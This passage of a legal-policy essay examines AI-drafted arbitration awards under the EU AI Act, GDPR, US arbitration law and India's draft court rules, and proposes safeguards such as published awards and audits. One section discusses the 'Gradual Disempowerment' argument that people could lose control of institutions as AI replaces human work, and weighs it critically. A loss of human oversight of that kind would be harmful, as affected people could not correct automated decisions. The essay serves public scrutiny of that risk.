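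Under the draft Commission guidelines, software is high-risk if it drafts a decision, or if it picks precedents and suggests how they apply. Software that transcribes a hearing, searches the evidence or corrects an arbitrator's grammar is not high-risk. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out that putting a human in charge does not change the classification. AI-led and AI-only services are therefore high-risk, but many AI-assisted arbitrations are not.

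The duties depend on whether someone is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, ensure it keeps logs, and assess whether it complies with the Act. A deployer uses the system professionally and must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell individuals when the system helps make decisions about them.

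The AAA would probably be the provider if it offered its AI Arbitrator in Europe, even though another company helped build the system and OpenAI supplies the models. The human arbitrator would be a deployer, and the AAA might be one too, since the draft counts arbitration institutions as dispute resolution bodies. Kluwer Arbitration Blog objects that institutions administer cases and leave the decision to the arbitrators. The objection is right about traditional arbitration but less persuasive when the institution runs the software that proposes who should win.

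An arbitrator who uses an ordinary chatbot could have heavier duties than one who uses the AAA's platform. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An arbitrator who asks a chatbot to draft an award might therefore have to produce technical documentation for a model they did not build and cannot inspect. Few arbitrators could do that, so they may turn to purpose-built tools instead.

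The Act does not expressly ban AI-only arbitration. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and can disregard or reverse their output. A service whose output nobody could reverse would have difficulty complying. The Act requires two people to confirm a match in some uses of biometric identification, but it doesn't require a person to approve each decision in an arbitration. Recital 61 states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", but that sentence is about judges, and a recital can't create a duty by itself.

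A provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The parties' consent is no defence, because the provider and deployer owe these duties under public law. The Act does not invalidate the resulting award, so a losing party would have to challenge it under national arbitration law or, if the award is foreign, on the public-policy ground in the New York Convention.

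The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes the amending regulation that postponed them, which came into force on July 27. They now apply to systems listed in Annex III from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then have a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. An AI arbitration service that kept replacing its model could find it hard to rely on the grace period.

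The Act's reach beyond the EU is also unclear. It applies to deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. If an arbitrator in Chicago uses AI to draft an award against a factory in Lyon, enforcing the award in France might count as using the output there, but the draft guidelines don't address this.

### A right to human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A binding award has legal effects even when only a $60 phone bill is at stake. Two companies arguing over furniture can't rely on the article, because it protects only individuals.

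Individuals can give up part of this protection. Article 22 allows a fully automated decision if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract between that person and the organisation controlling the data, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. When the decision depends on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The customer can therefore agree to let software decide first, but a contract can't make its decision final by removing the right to human intervention.

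Consent under the GDPR must also be freely given, and the person can withdraw it. A box that customers must tick to get a phone plan would be weak evidence of free consent. Withdrawing consent would not make earlier processing unlawful, but a customer who withdrew it halfway through a case could leave the provider without a legal basis for continuing.

Article 22 does not apply to an AI-led award if the human arbitrator really decides the case, but merely signing the award may not be enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a draft award could be the automated decision if the arbitrator routinely signed whatever the software produced. Breaches of Article 22 can lead to fines of up to €20 million or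 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's revised directive on consumer dispute bodies, adopted in 2025, similarly gives the parties a right to have a natural person review the outcome of an automated procedure. Member states have until 2028 to apply it. The directive sets standards for dispute bodies that national authorities have approved, so a private provider without that approval could fall outside it.

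The Digital Services Act covers some decisions that platforms carry out themselves. Suppose a marketplace suspends a seller's account for allegedly offering counterfeit jackets. Under Article 20, the seller can complain to the platform, which may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Under Article 21, the seller can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. That body may use AI, but it cannot impose a binding solution, and the seller can still go to court. Small platforms are generally exempt. Neither article covers a dispute between a buyer and a seller over who should get the money for a torn jacket.

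### India's draft rules for courts

On June 3, 2026, the Supreme Court of India published 57 draft regulations on the use of AI in courts. They would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and hold only the human decision-maker accountable. They don't apply to arbitration.

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* (2026) argues that arbitration should not simply copy them. A court is a single public institution, while lawyers, arbitrators and arbitral institutions use AI for different purposes and owe different duties. The article would let arbitrators use AI to prepare a timetable or a chronology of undisputed facts, which they could then adopt as their own. It treats summaries of the parties' arguments as a harder case, because deciding what to leave out can involve judgment.

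The draft could still affect arbitration indirectly. In a judgment of July 2, the Supreme Court criticised two company-law tribunals for relying on precedents that AI had invented, and held that AI may be used only "in aid of adjudication". A party that lost before an AI arbitrator could cite the judgment and the draft when asking an Indian court to annul the award as contrary to public policy. The argument might well fail, because a duty of public judges is not automatically a fundamental principle that binds companies in a private arbitration.

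### What each approach leaves untouched

| Rule | AI-assisted | AI-led | AI-only | Effect of consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1282.1 | Allowed, but arbitrators must disclose AI-generated information from outside the record | Probably banned, unless the FAA displaces the ban | Arguably not covered if the contract names the software itself | Probably none |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Mostly untouched if the tool only organises or edits | High-risk duties | High-risk duties, but no express ban | None |
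| GDPR, Article 22 | Untouched | Untouched if a human really decides | Restricted for individuals, untouched between companies | Permits automation, but not the loss of human review |
| Revised consumer dispute directive | Untouched if a human conducts the procedure | Depends on how far the procedure is automated | Human review on request, before approved bodies | Should not remove the right to review |
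| India's draft regulations | Courts only | Courts only | Courts only | Not applicable |

California's ban is the simplest to state, but it applies regardless of how well the software works. The losing party also still has to find out that the arbitrator used it.

The AI Act is better suited to faults that a single party could never detect. A customer disputing one phone bill can't tell whether a model slightly favours companies, but a provider that has to test its system and keep logs might notice. The Act does much less for someone who wants a person to hear the case, since a provider can meet its duties without having anyone read every file.

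A right to human review brings in a person only if the customer knows about the right and thinks the claim is worth more effort. Many people with a $60 claim will not ask for a review. The reviewer might also start from the software's reasons and accept them too readily, as an arbitrator in an AI-led case might.

None of these rules would apply to the builder and the subcontractor in Chicago, because they are companies, their seat is outside California, and nobody would use the output in Europe. If they named software as their arbitrator, the main legal obstacle would be persuading a court to treat its answer as an award.

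## Whether private contracts let machine authority escape public oversight

California's ban on delegation and the EU's AI Act do not reach the builder and the subcontractor in Chicago. If enough people were in the same position, software could come to decide a large share of private disputes without any legislature having voted for it. The argument behind this worry has five steps:

1. Contracts can give AI systems the authority to make binding decisions.
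2. Courts enforce those decisions with little review.
3. Standard-form contracts can extend this authority to millions of people.
4. Confidentiality hides mistakes and keeps public case law from developing.
5. Machines therefore gain a power much like a court's, which no legislature has approved.

Critics of arbitration made most of these points about human arbitrators long before language models could draft an award, so it matters which points AI changes.

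### What the parties can hand over

AI-led arbitration is the best support for the first premise, because a court will probably enforce an award that software drafted and a human arbitrator signed. A marketplace that already holds the disputed money can let software decide alone.

Private contracts can give AI systems a large share in binding decisions, and outsiders can't easily measure how large. An American court would probably refuse to confirm an award from software alone, and the human arbitrator in an AI-led case can reject the software's draft. These safeguards are the best objection to the claim that contracts let machine authority escape public oversight, and they refute its simplest form. But if the arbitrator signs every draft without reading it, the software is effectively deciding the cases, and the losing party can rarely prove that this happened.

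### *Hall Street* and the limits of review

Parties who distrust an AI system might want a judge to review its decision. Under *Hall Street v. Mattel*, they can't get review on the merits through the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), even if both want it.

Mattel's lease made it pay for any failure to follow environmental laws on the site. The well water there turned out to contain high levels of an industrial chemical. The arbitrator ruled for Mattel, reasoning that Oregon's law on testing drinking water protected human health and so was not an environmental law. The trial judge held that this was a legal error, and the arbitrator then ruled for the landlord. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the appeals court told the judge to return to the original award and confirm it unless the FAA itself gave grounds to set it aside or change it.

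The Supreme Court took the same view of the FAA. It sent the case back only because the parties had agreed to wider review during a lawsuit, with the judge's approval, which might have given the judge other authority to honor their agreement. Justice Souter wrote that the statutory grounds deal with extreme conduct such as fraud, which differs in kind from an ordinary mistake of law. He also compared section 9 with section 5, which requires courts to appoint an arbitrator "if no method be provided". Congress evidently knew how to write a rule that applies only when the contract is silent, but it did not write section 9 that way.

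Two firms can agree to give up a judge's opinion on the merits, but a court applying the FAA won't let them restore it by contract. If they choose AI-led arbitration and ask a judge to correct any legal error that the human arbitrator missed, the court will ignore the request.

Parties have two ways around this. *Hall Street* left open broader review under state law, and later in 2008 California's supreme court held in *Cable Connection v. DIRECTV* that parties can agree to have the state's courts review an award for legal error. Parties can also agree to an appeal within the arbitration, for example under the American Arbitration Association's optional rules, which let a panel of appeal arbitrators correct serious mistakes before an award becomes final. Businesses that want more review can therefore often arrange it, but a customer can't because the company writes the contract alone and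 has little reason to offer an appeal.

### When a wrong award is worth challenging

Review also has to be worth paying for. Suppose the builder really owes nothing, but an AI-led award orders it to pay $20,000. The other figures in this example are invented too:

- A lawyer charges $8,000 to ask a court to annul the award, and the builder can't recover the fee.
- If the court annuls the award, the firms arbitrate again, which costs the builder $3,000.
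- The builder has a 70% chance of winning the new arbitration.

An annulment is then worth $11,000 to the builder, which is 70% of $20,000, less the $3,000. Challenging the award makes financial sense only if the chance of annulment times $11,000 exceeds $8,000, so the builder needs more than about a 73% chance of annulment.

| The builder's complaint | Invented chance of annulment | Average result of a challenge | Award at which a challenge breaks even |
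|---|---|---|---|
| The award misreads the contract | 5% | Loss of $7,450 | About $233,000 |
| The award relies on invented cases | 40% | Loss of $3,600 | About $33,000 |
| The award misreads the contract, and the court may correct legal errors | 60% | Loss of $1,400 | About $23,000 |

On these figures, the builder should pay the wrong award in all three situations. Even with the kind of review that the parties in *Hall Street* wanted, shown in the last row, a challenge loses money. A challenge would pay off only if the court settled the claim itself instead of sending it back to arbitration. For a claim of this size, the cost of going to court matters at least as much as the limits on what the court may review.

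A $20,000 court judgment is often not worth appealing either, as defenders of arbitration can fairly reply, but other people's appeals help to correct the law. If trial judges keep misreading a common contract term, someone with more at stake will eventually appeal, and the ruling will bind the judges who hear later cases. A challenge to an arbitration award rarely corrects the law in this way, because the court hearing it doesn't decide what the contract means.

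Uncorrected mistakes are more serious when software repeats them. Suppose a model wrongly denies $60 refunds to 1,000 customers. Together they lose $60,000, and on the same invented figures a joint challenge with a 40% chance of success would be worth bringing. But no single customer would spend $8,000 to recover $60, and the contract may forbid them to act together. The second premise therefore still holds almost entirely. It was already true of human arbitrators, but AI could make the consequences worse.

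### How arbitration clauses reached millions of people

Private contracts have already moved a class of disputes out of court in the United States. Resnik (2015), in *Diffusing Disputes*, writes that the duty to arbitrate rested on consent from 1925 until the mid-1980s. The Supreme Court then began to enforce clauses that companies imposed on customers and job applicants. Horton cites an estimate that such clauses covered 60 million non-union workers by 2017. This happened without a new law from Congress. Companies changed their form contracts and the Court reinterpreted an old statute, and AI arbitration could spread the same way.

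However, the number of decisions grew far less than the number of clauses. Resnik describes mass production of arbitration clauses "without a mass of arbitrations". By Resnik, Garlock and Wang's count, for example, between one in 1.8 million and one in 940,000 AT&T wireless customers filed for arbitration against the company each year.

The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) caseload is similarly lopsided. Its *2025 Annual Report* counts more than 580,000 new cases, but about 88% came from New York's no-fault car insurance system, in which state law gives claimants the option of arbitration. Only 9,419 were individual consumer disputes and 4,439 were individual employment disputes. Those two figures appear to leave out mass arbitrations. The AAA's *Mass Arbitration in Transition* counts nearly 250 of these since 2023, ranging from 25 claims to tens of thousands.

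The third premise is therefore right about clauses but not, so far, about decisions. A company could put 100 million people under an AI system's authority by contract, yet the system might hear fewer than 100 of their disputes a year. Resnik sees that gap as the main injury, because people who can't sue and don't arbitrate lose their rights without anyone deciding their claims. It would make little difference to them whether the arbitrator was a person or a program.

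Cheaper arbitration might narrow the gap. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Private Power, Public Harm* (2025) defends arbitration as an efficient forum for consumers and employees as courts face growing constraints. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it also complains that lawyers use mass arbitration to extract settlements regardless of merit, but its point about access is serious. If a free AI service led 100,000 phone customers a year to bring claims, many more people would get an answer. Software would also have far more power over them than human arbitrators ever had, so the third premise will become truer as AI arbitration becomes more useful to consumers.

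### What confidentiality hides

Glover (2015), in *Disappearing Claims and the Erosion of Substantive Law*, argues that arbitration contracts let companies rewrite the law by making many legal claims worthless in practice. They can do this almost entirely out of public view, through contract terms that few people read. Customers may still have a legal right to a refund, but a company has little reason to respect that right if no one can effectively pursue a claim against it.

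Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, gives the example of Wells Fargo, which opened 5 million unauthorized accounts over about 14 years. When customers sued, the bank relied on arbitration clauses in their customer agreements, even though the disputes concerned accounts they had never agreed to open. The misconduct still became public, and in 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to resolve potential criminal and civil liability. Open lawsuits might have exposed more of the misconduct sooner than private arbitration did.

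The best objection to the fourth premise is that arbitration is less secret than it seems. Resnik traces its secrecy to the businesses that shaped it and wanted to keep their disputes private, but also points out that the FAA lets parties take awards to court, where filings are usually public. Outsiders can also get some data without a lawsuit. Price (2018), in *Legal Research Tools*, describes an open archive of AAA consumer data that Resnik built with research assistants and law librarians at Yale. Researchers can use it to learn how often people arbitrate, but not whether the awards were right.

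The lack of case law matters more when one model decides every case, because its interpretation of a clause can work like a legal rule without any published opinions for lawyers to criticize.

As a partial remedy, Gandall and colleagues would like parties to be able to ask Arbitrus for an "advisory order", which would tell them how it would rule before they act. The first version of Arbitrus did not offer this. A customer could use it to find out what the contract allows, which no human arbitrator would reveal in advance. But the founders expect companies to use it more than busy consumers do, including to search for profitable gaps in a contract. The answers would also go only to the parties, so journalists and legislators would not see them.

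The fourth premise survives for the content of awards, but it is too strong for the basic numbers, at least in consumer cases.

### Arbitration as a testing ground

Broyde and Mei see the private setting as an advantage. They point out that the share of federal civil cases that ended in a trial fell by 84% between 1962 and 2002, while arbitration grew and came to resemble litigation, with document requests and witness depositions. They argue that courts could adopt AI later if it works in arbitration, and that any failure there will be contained. They compare this with colonial Rhode Island, whose separation of church and state later became a principle of the U.S. Constitution.

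This is a sensible way to introduce a risky technology, provided other people can see the results. Everyone could see how Rhode Island treated religious minorities, but a court wanting to learn from AI arbitration would mostly have to rely on what the provider chose to publish. Broyde and Mei call for research comparing AI with human arbitration, but researchers could do little of it without access to the files.

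A fair experiment also needs volunteers and some way of stopping it. Standard-form clauses would enroll people without their knowledge, and no one has set an error rate at which a provider would have to withdraw its software. Broyde and Mei's case is strongest for businesses that choose AI knowingly and let researchers read the awards, and it doesn't support confidential AI arbitration for consumers.

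### The "Arbitration State"

Gandall and colleagues hope for and predict an "Arbitration State", a private legal system that would take over much of the courts' work and make legislatures far less relevant.

They expect this to happen in two areas of life. They think cheap, immediate decisions will beat slow courts in what they call "free choice" areas, such as ordinary contracts, where people can already replace much of public law with their own terms. In "forced choice" areas, such as criminal and constitutional law, the government has decided to be supreme, but they expect these areas to matter less as people spend more of their lives on company-owned platforms. The government would end up looking after the physical world, and might adopt automated judges itself to stay competitive.

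They like this prospect because people could choose the law that binds them by choosing a platform, and might eventually get terms written for each user. They argue that even a well-run democracy imposes the majority's wishes on the minority. But they admit that their argument fails for customers who can't bargain, and that there is no real answer to this objection. They write that with Arbitrus such customers "just lose faster and more transparently".

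The prediction about free choice is plausible for companies that deal with each other regularly. But both sides have to agree to arbitration, so a low price is not enough. Inexpensive arbitration has existed for consumer disputes for years, and hardly anyone has used it.

The prediction about forced choice confuses a company's control over its own property with the authority a contract gives an arbitrator. Its example is social media, with a citation to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected speech. A platform can remove a post from its own website without an arbitrator's award. No arbitration clause could let an AI system convict someone of theft or decide the rights of a person who never signed it.

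Gandall and colleagues are more persuasive about who would gain. On privately owned platforms, they write, "law will be what the company says it is". If so, the company that writes the contract and chooses the software holds most of the power, and the machine has power only in a loose sense.

### Whether any legislature approved this power

Congress approved private arbitration in 1925, before software existed. In 2017 it cancelled a federal rule that would have stopped banks and other financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions. In 2022 it allowed people with sexual assault and harassment claims to avoid arbitration clauses. Congress has therefore had chances to restrict standard-form arbitration and has mostly left it alone, but it has never voted on whether a machine may be the arbitrator.

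Disputing, an arbitration blog, summarizes an article in which the law professor Noll argues that no reliable test separates public disputes from private ones. Dividing disputes between courts and arbitrators is then a political choice, which an institution accountable to voters should ideally make. This supports the complaint in the fifth step, since companies and judges would currently decide whether to let software arbitrate. The remedy also follows from the argument, because Congress is accountable to voters and can amend the FAA at any time.

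Legislatures have already begun to act, as California's SB 574 and the EU's AI Act show. The FAA may prevent American states from going much further, but Congress could remove that obstacle. It may not do so, however, and abuses that happen in private may never reach its agenda.

Courts also still enforce awards, and a judge can refuse to confirm one if the software ignored half the evidence. Providers who want enforceable awards have to take this into account. But courts have little influence over awards that losers pay voluntarily, and even less over platforms that transfer the money themselves.

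Firms that can choose another forum can check machine authority by avoiding AI arbitration, as most businesses apparently have done with the AAA's AI Arbitrator. But a phone customer whose contract rules out a lawsuit can usually avoid it only by dropping the claim.

Under a statute that Congress wrote for human arbitrators, companies can give software a growing role in settling other people's legal claims, and the public has few ways to find out how well the software does this. This conclusion holds up better than the broader claim that machines have escaped public oversight, which is too strong.

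### Many small handovers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a broader version of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI system trying to seize power. The economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. If AI replaces that work, institutions will have less need to keep people satisfied. Each replacement can be a sensible, voluntary decision, and anyone who refuses may lose out to competitors who don't.

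In a short section on the legal system, they expect AI to draft more laws and perhaps make judicial decisions, which would leave less room for human discretion and could make the law too complex for people to use without AI.

Arbitration fits the first part of this account surprisingly well. A company that keeps paying human arbitrators will have higher costs than a rival that switches to software, so companies may switch even if none of them wants to reduce human influence over the law. If software handles the simple cases, new arbitrators will also have fewer chances to learn the job, and in time fewer people may be able to spot a bad draft.

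Mass arbitration gave Uber's drivers and Amazon's customers some power over those companies because each claim brought another fee, largely for human work. If software could decide each claim for a few dollars, a company could answer all of them cheaply and keep its arbitration clause. Customers would still have the right to arbitrate, but it would no longer give them any leverage.

The later stages fit less well. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that becomes effectively irreversible, but courts can refuse to enforce an arbitration clause, Congress can ban it, and two businesses can replace it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that institutions don't reliably correct each other, because a company that profits from automation can spend the profits on lobbying to protect it. Business groups already lobby hard over arbitration, but their influence on Congress is a familiar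 problem in human politics that voters have sometimes overcome.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one, noting that such accounts assume both uninterrupted progress in AI and a gradual loss of human power. In arbitration, the loss of human power is the more doubtful assumption, because models have improved quickly but the law on AI arbitrators has hardly changed and few parties seem to want them. Arbitration is therefore a good small example of how voluntary choices can weaken human influence, but weak evidence that the process would continue until it became irreversible. It would be more worrying if courts also handed their own decisions to AI, since courts are supposed to catch arbitrators' abuses.

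### Safeguards for each premise

Resnik thinks sending disputes to private decision-makers could be constitutional if courts checked that the procedures were fair, both in advance and in practice, and if the public could see the proceedings and the results. The Supreme Court has not required these safeguards, but providers and legislatures could still adopt some of them.

| Safeguard | Premise it addresses | Main weakness |
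|---|---|---|
| Published awards | Confidentiality hides mistakes | Readers can't see the evidence behind an award |
| Provider statistics | Confidentiality, and the spread of clauses to millions of people | A win rate doesn't reveal who should have won |
| Independent audits | Little court review, and confidentiality | The auditor may depend on the provider for access and pay |
| Appeal to a human | Binding authority for AI, and little court review | Only people who ask for it benefit |

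Publishing awards has precedent, since the AAA's international division already publishes some, with the parties' details removed, through services such as Westlaw and Jus Mundi. An award drafted by software should also state which version of the software drafted it and whether the human arbitrator changed the result.

California already requires arbitration providers to publish data on their consumer cases, including the company's name, who won and how much the arbitrator charged. Legislators could add the software version. Statistics for each version would show a shift like the one in Kleros's test, where a newer model ruled for fewer of Lemon's customers, although someone would still have to work out which version was right.

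An auditor could do that by having experienced arbitrators decide a sample of closed cases afresh. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the auditor pays them $500 for each of 200 files. The audit costs $100,000, or $10 a case if the provider handles 10,000 cases a year. A customer who would never spend $8,000 to challenge a $60 award could easily afford a share of the audit's cost.

An appeal to a human would help the builder most. *Hall Street* doesn't prevent this, because the appeal takes place inside the arbitration. If the appeal cost $1,500 and the human could replace the award at once, the builder should appeal a wrong $20,000 award whenever the chance of success was above 7.5%, compared with 73% for the court challenge. For a $60 claim, the appeal would have to be free. The person hearing the appeal should read the evidence before the software's reasons.

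People would have a choice about entering the system only if companies asked for consent after a dispute arose, and none of these four measures requires that. A legislature would probably have to require the measures for consumer cases, because a company choosing a provider has little reason to prefer one that publishes its mistakes. State rules on reporting and audits should be easier to defend under the FAA than California's ban on delegation, because they let the parties keep the arbitrator they chose and let the court enforce the award.
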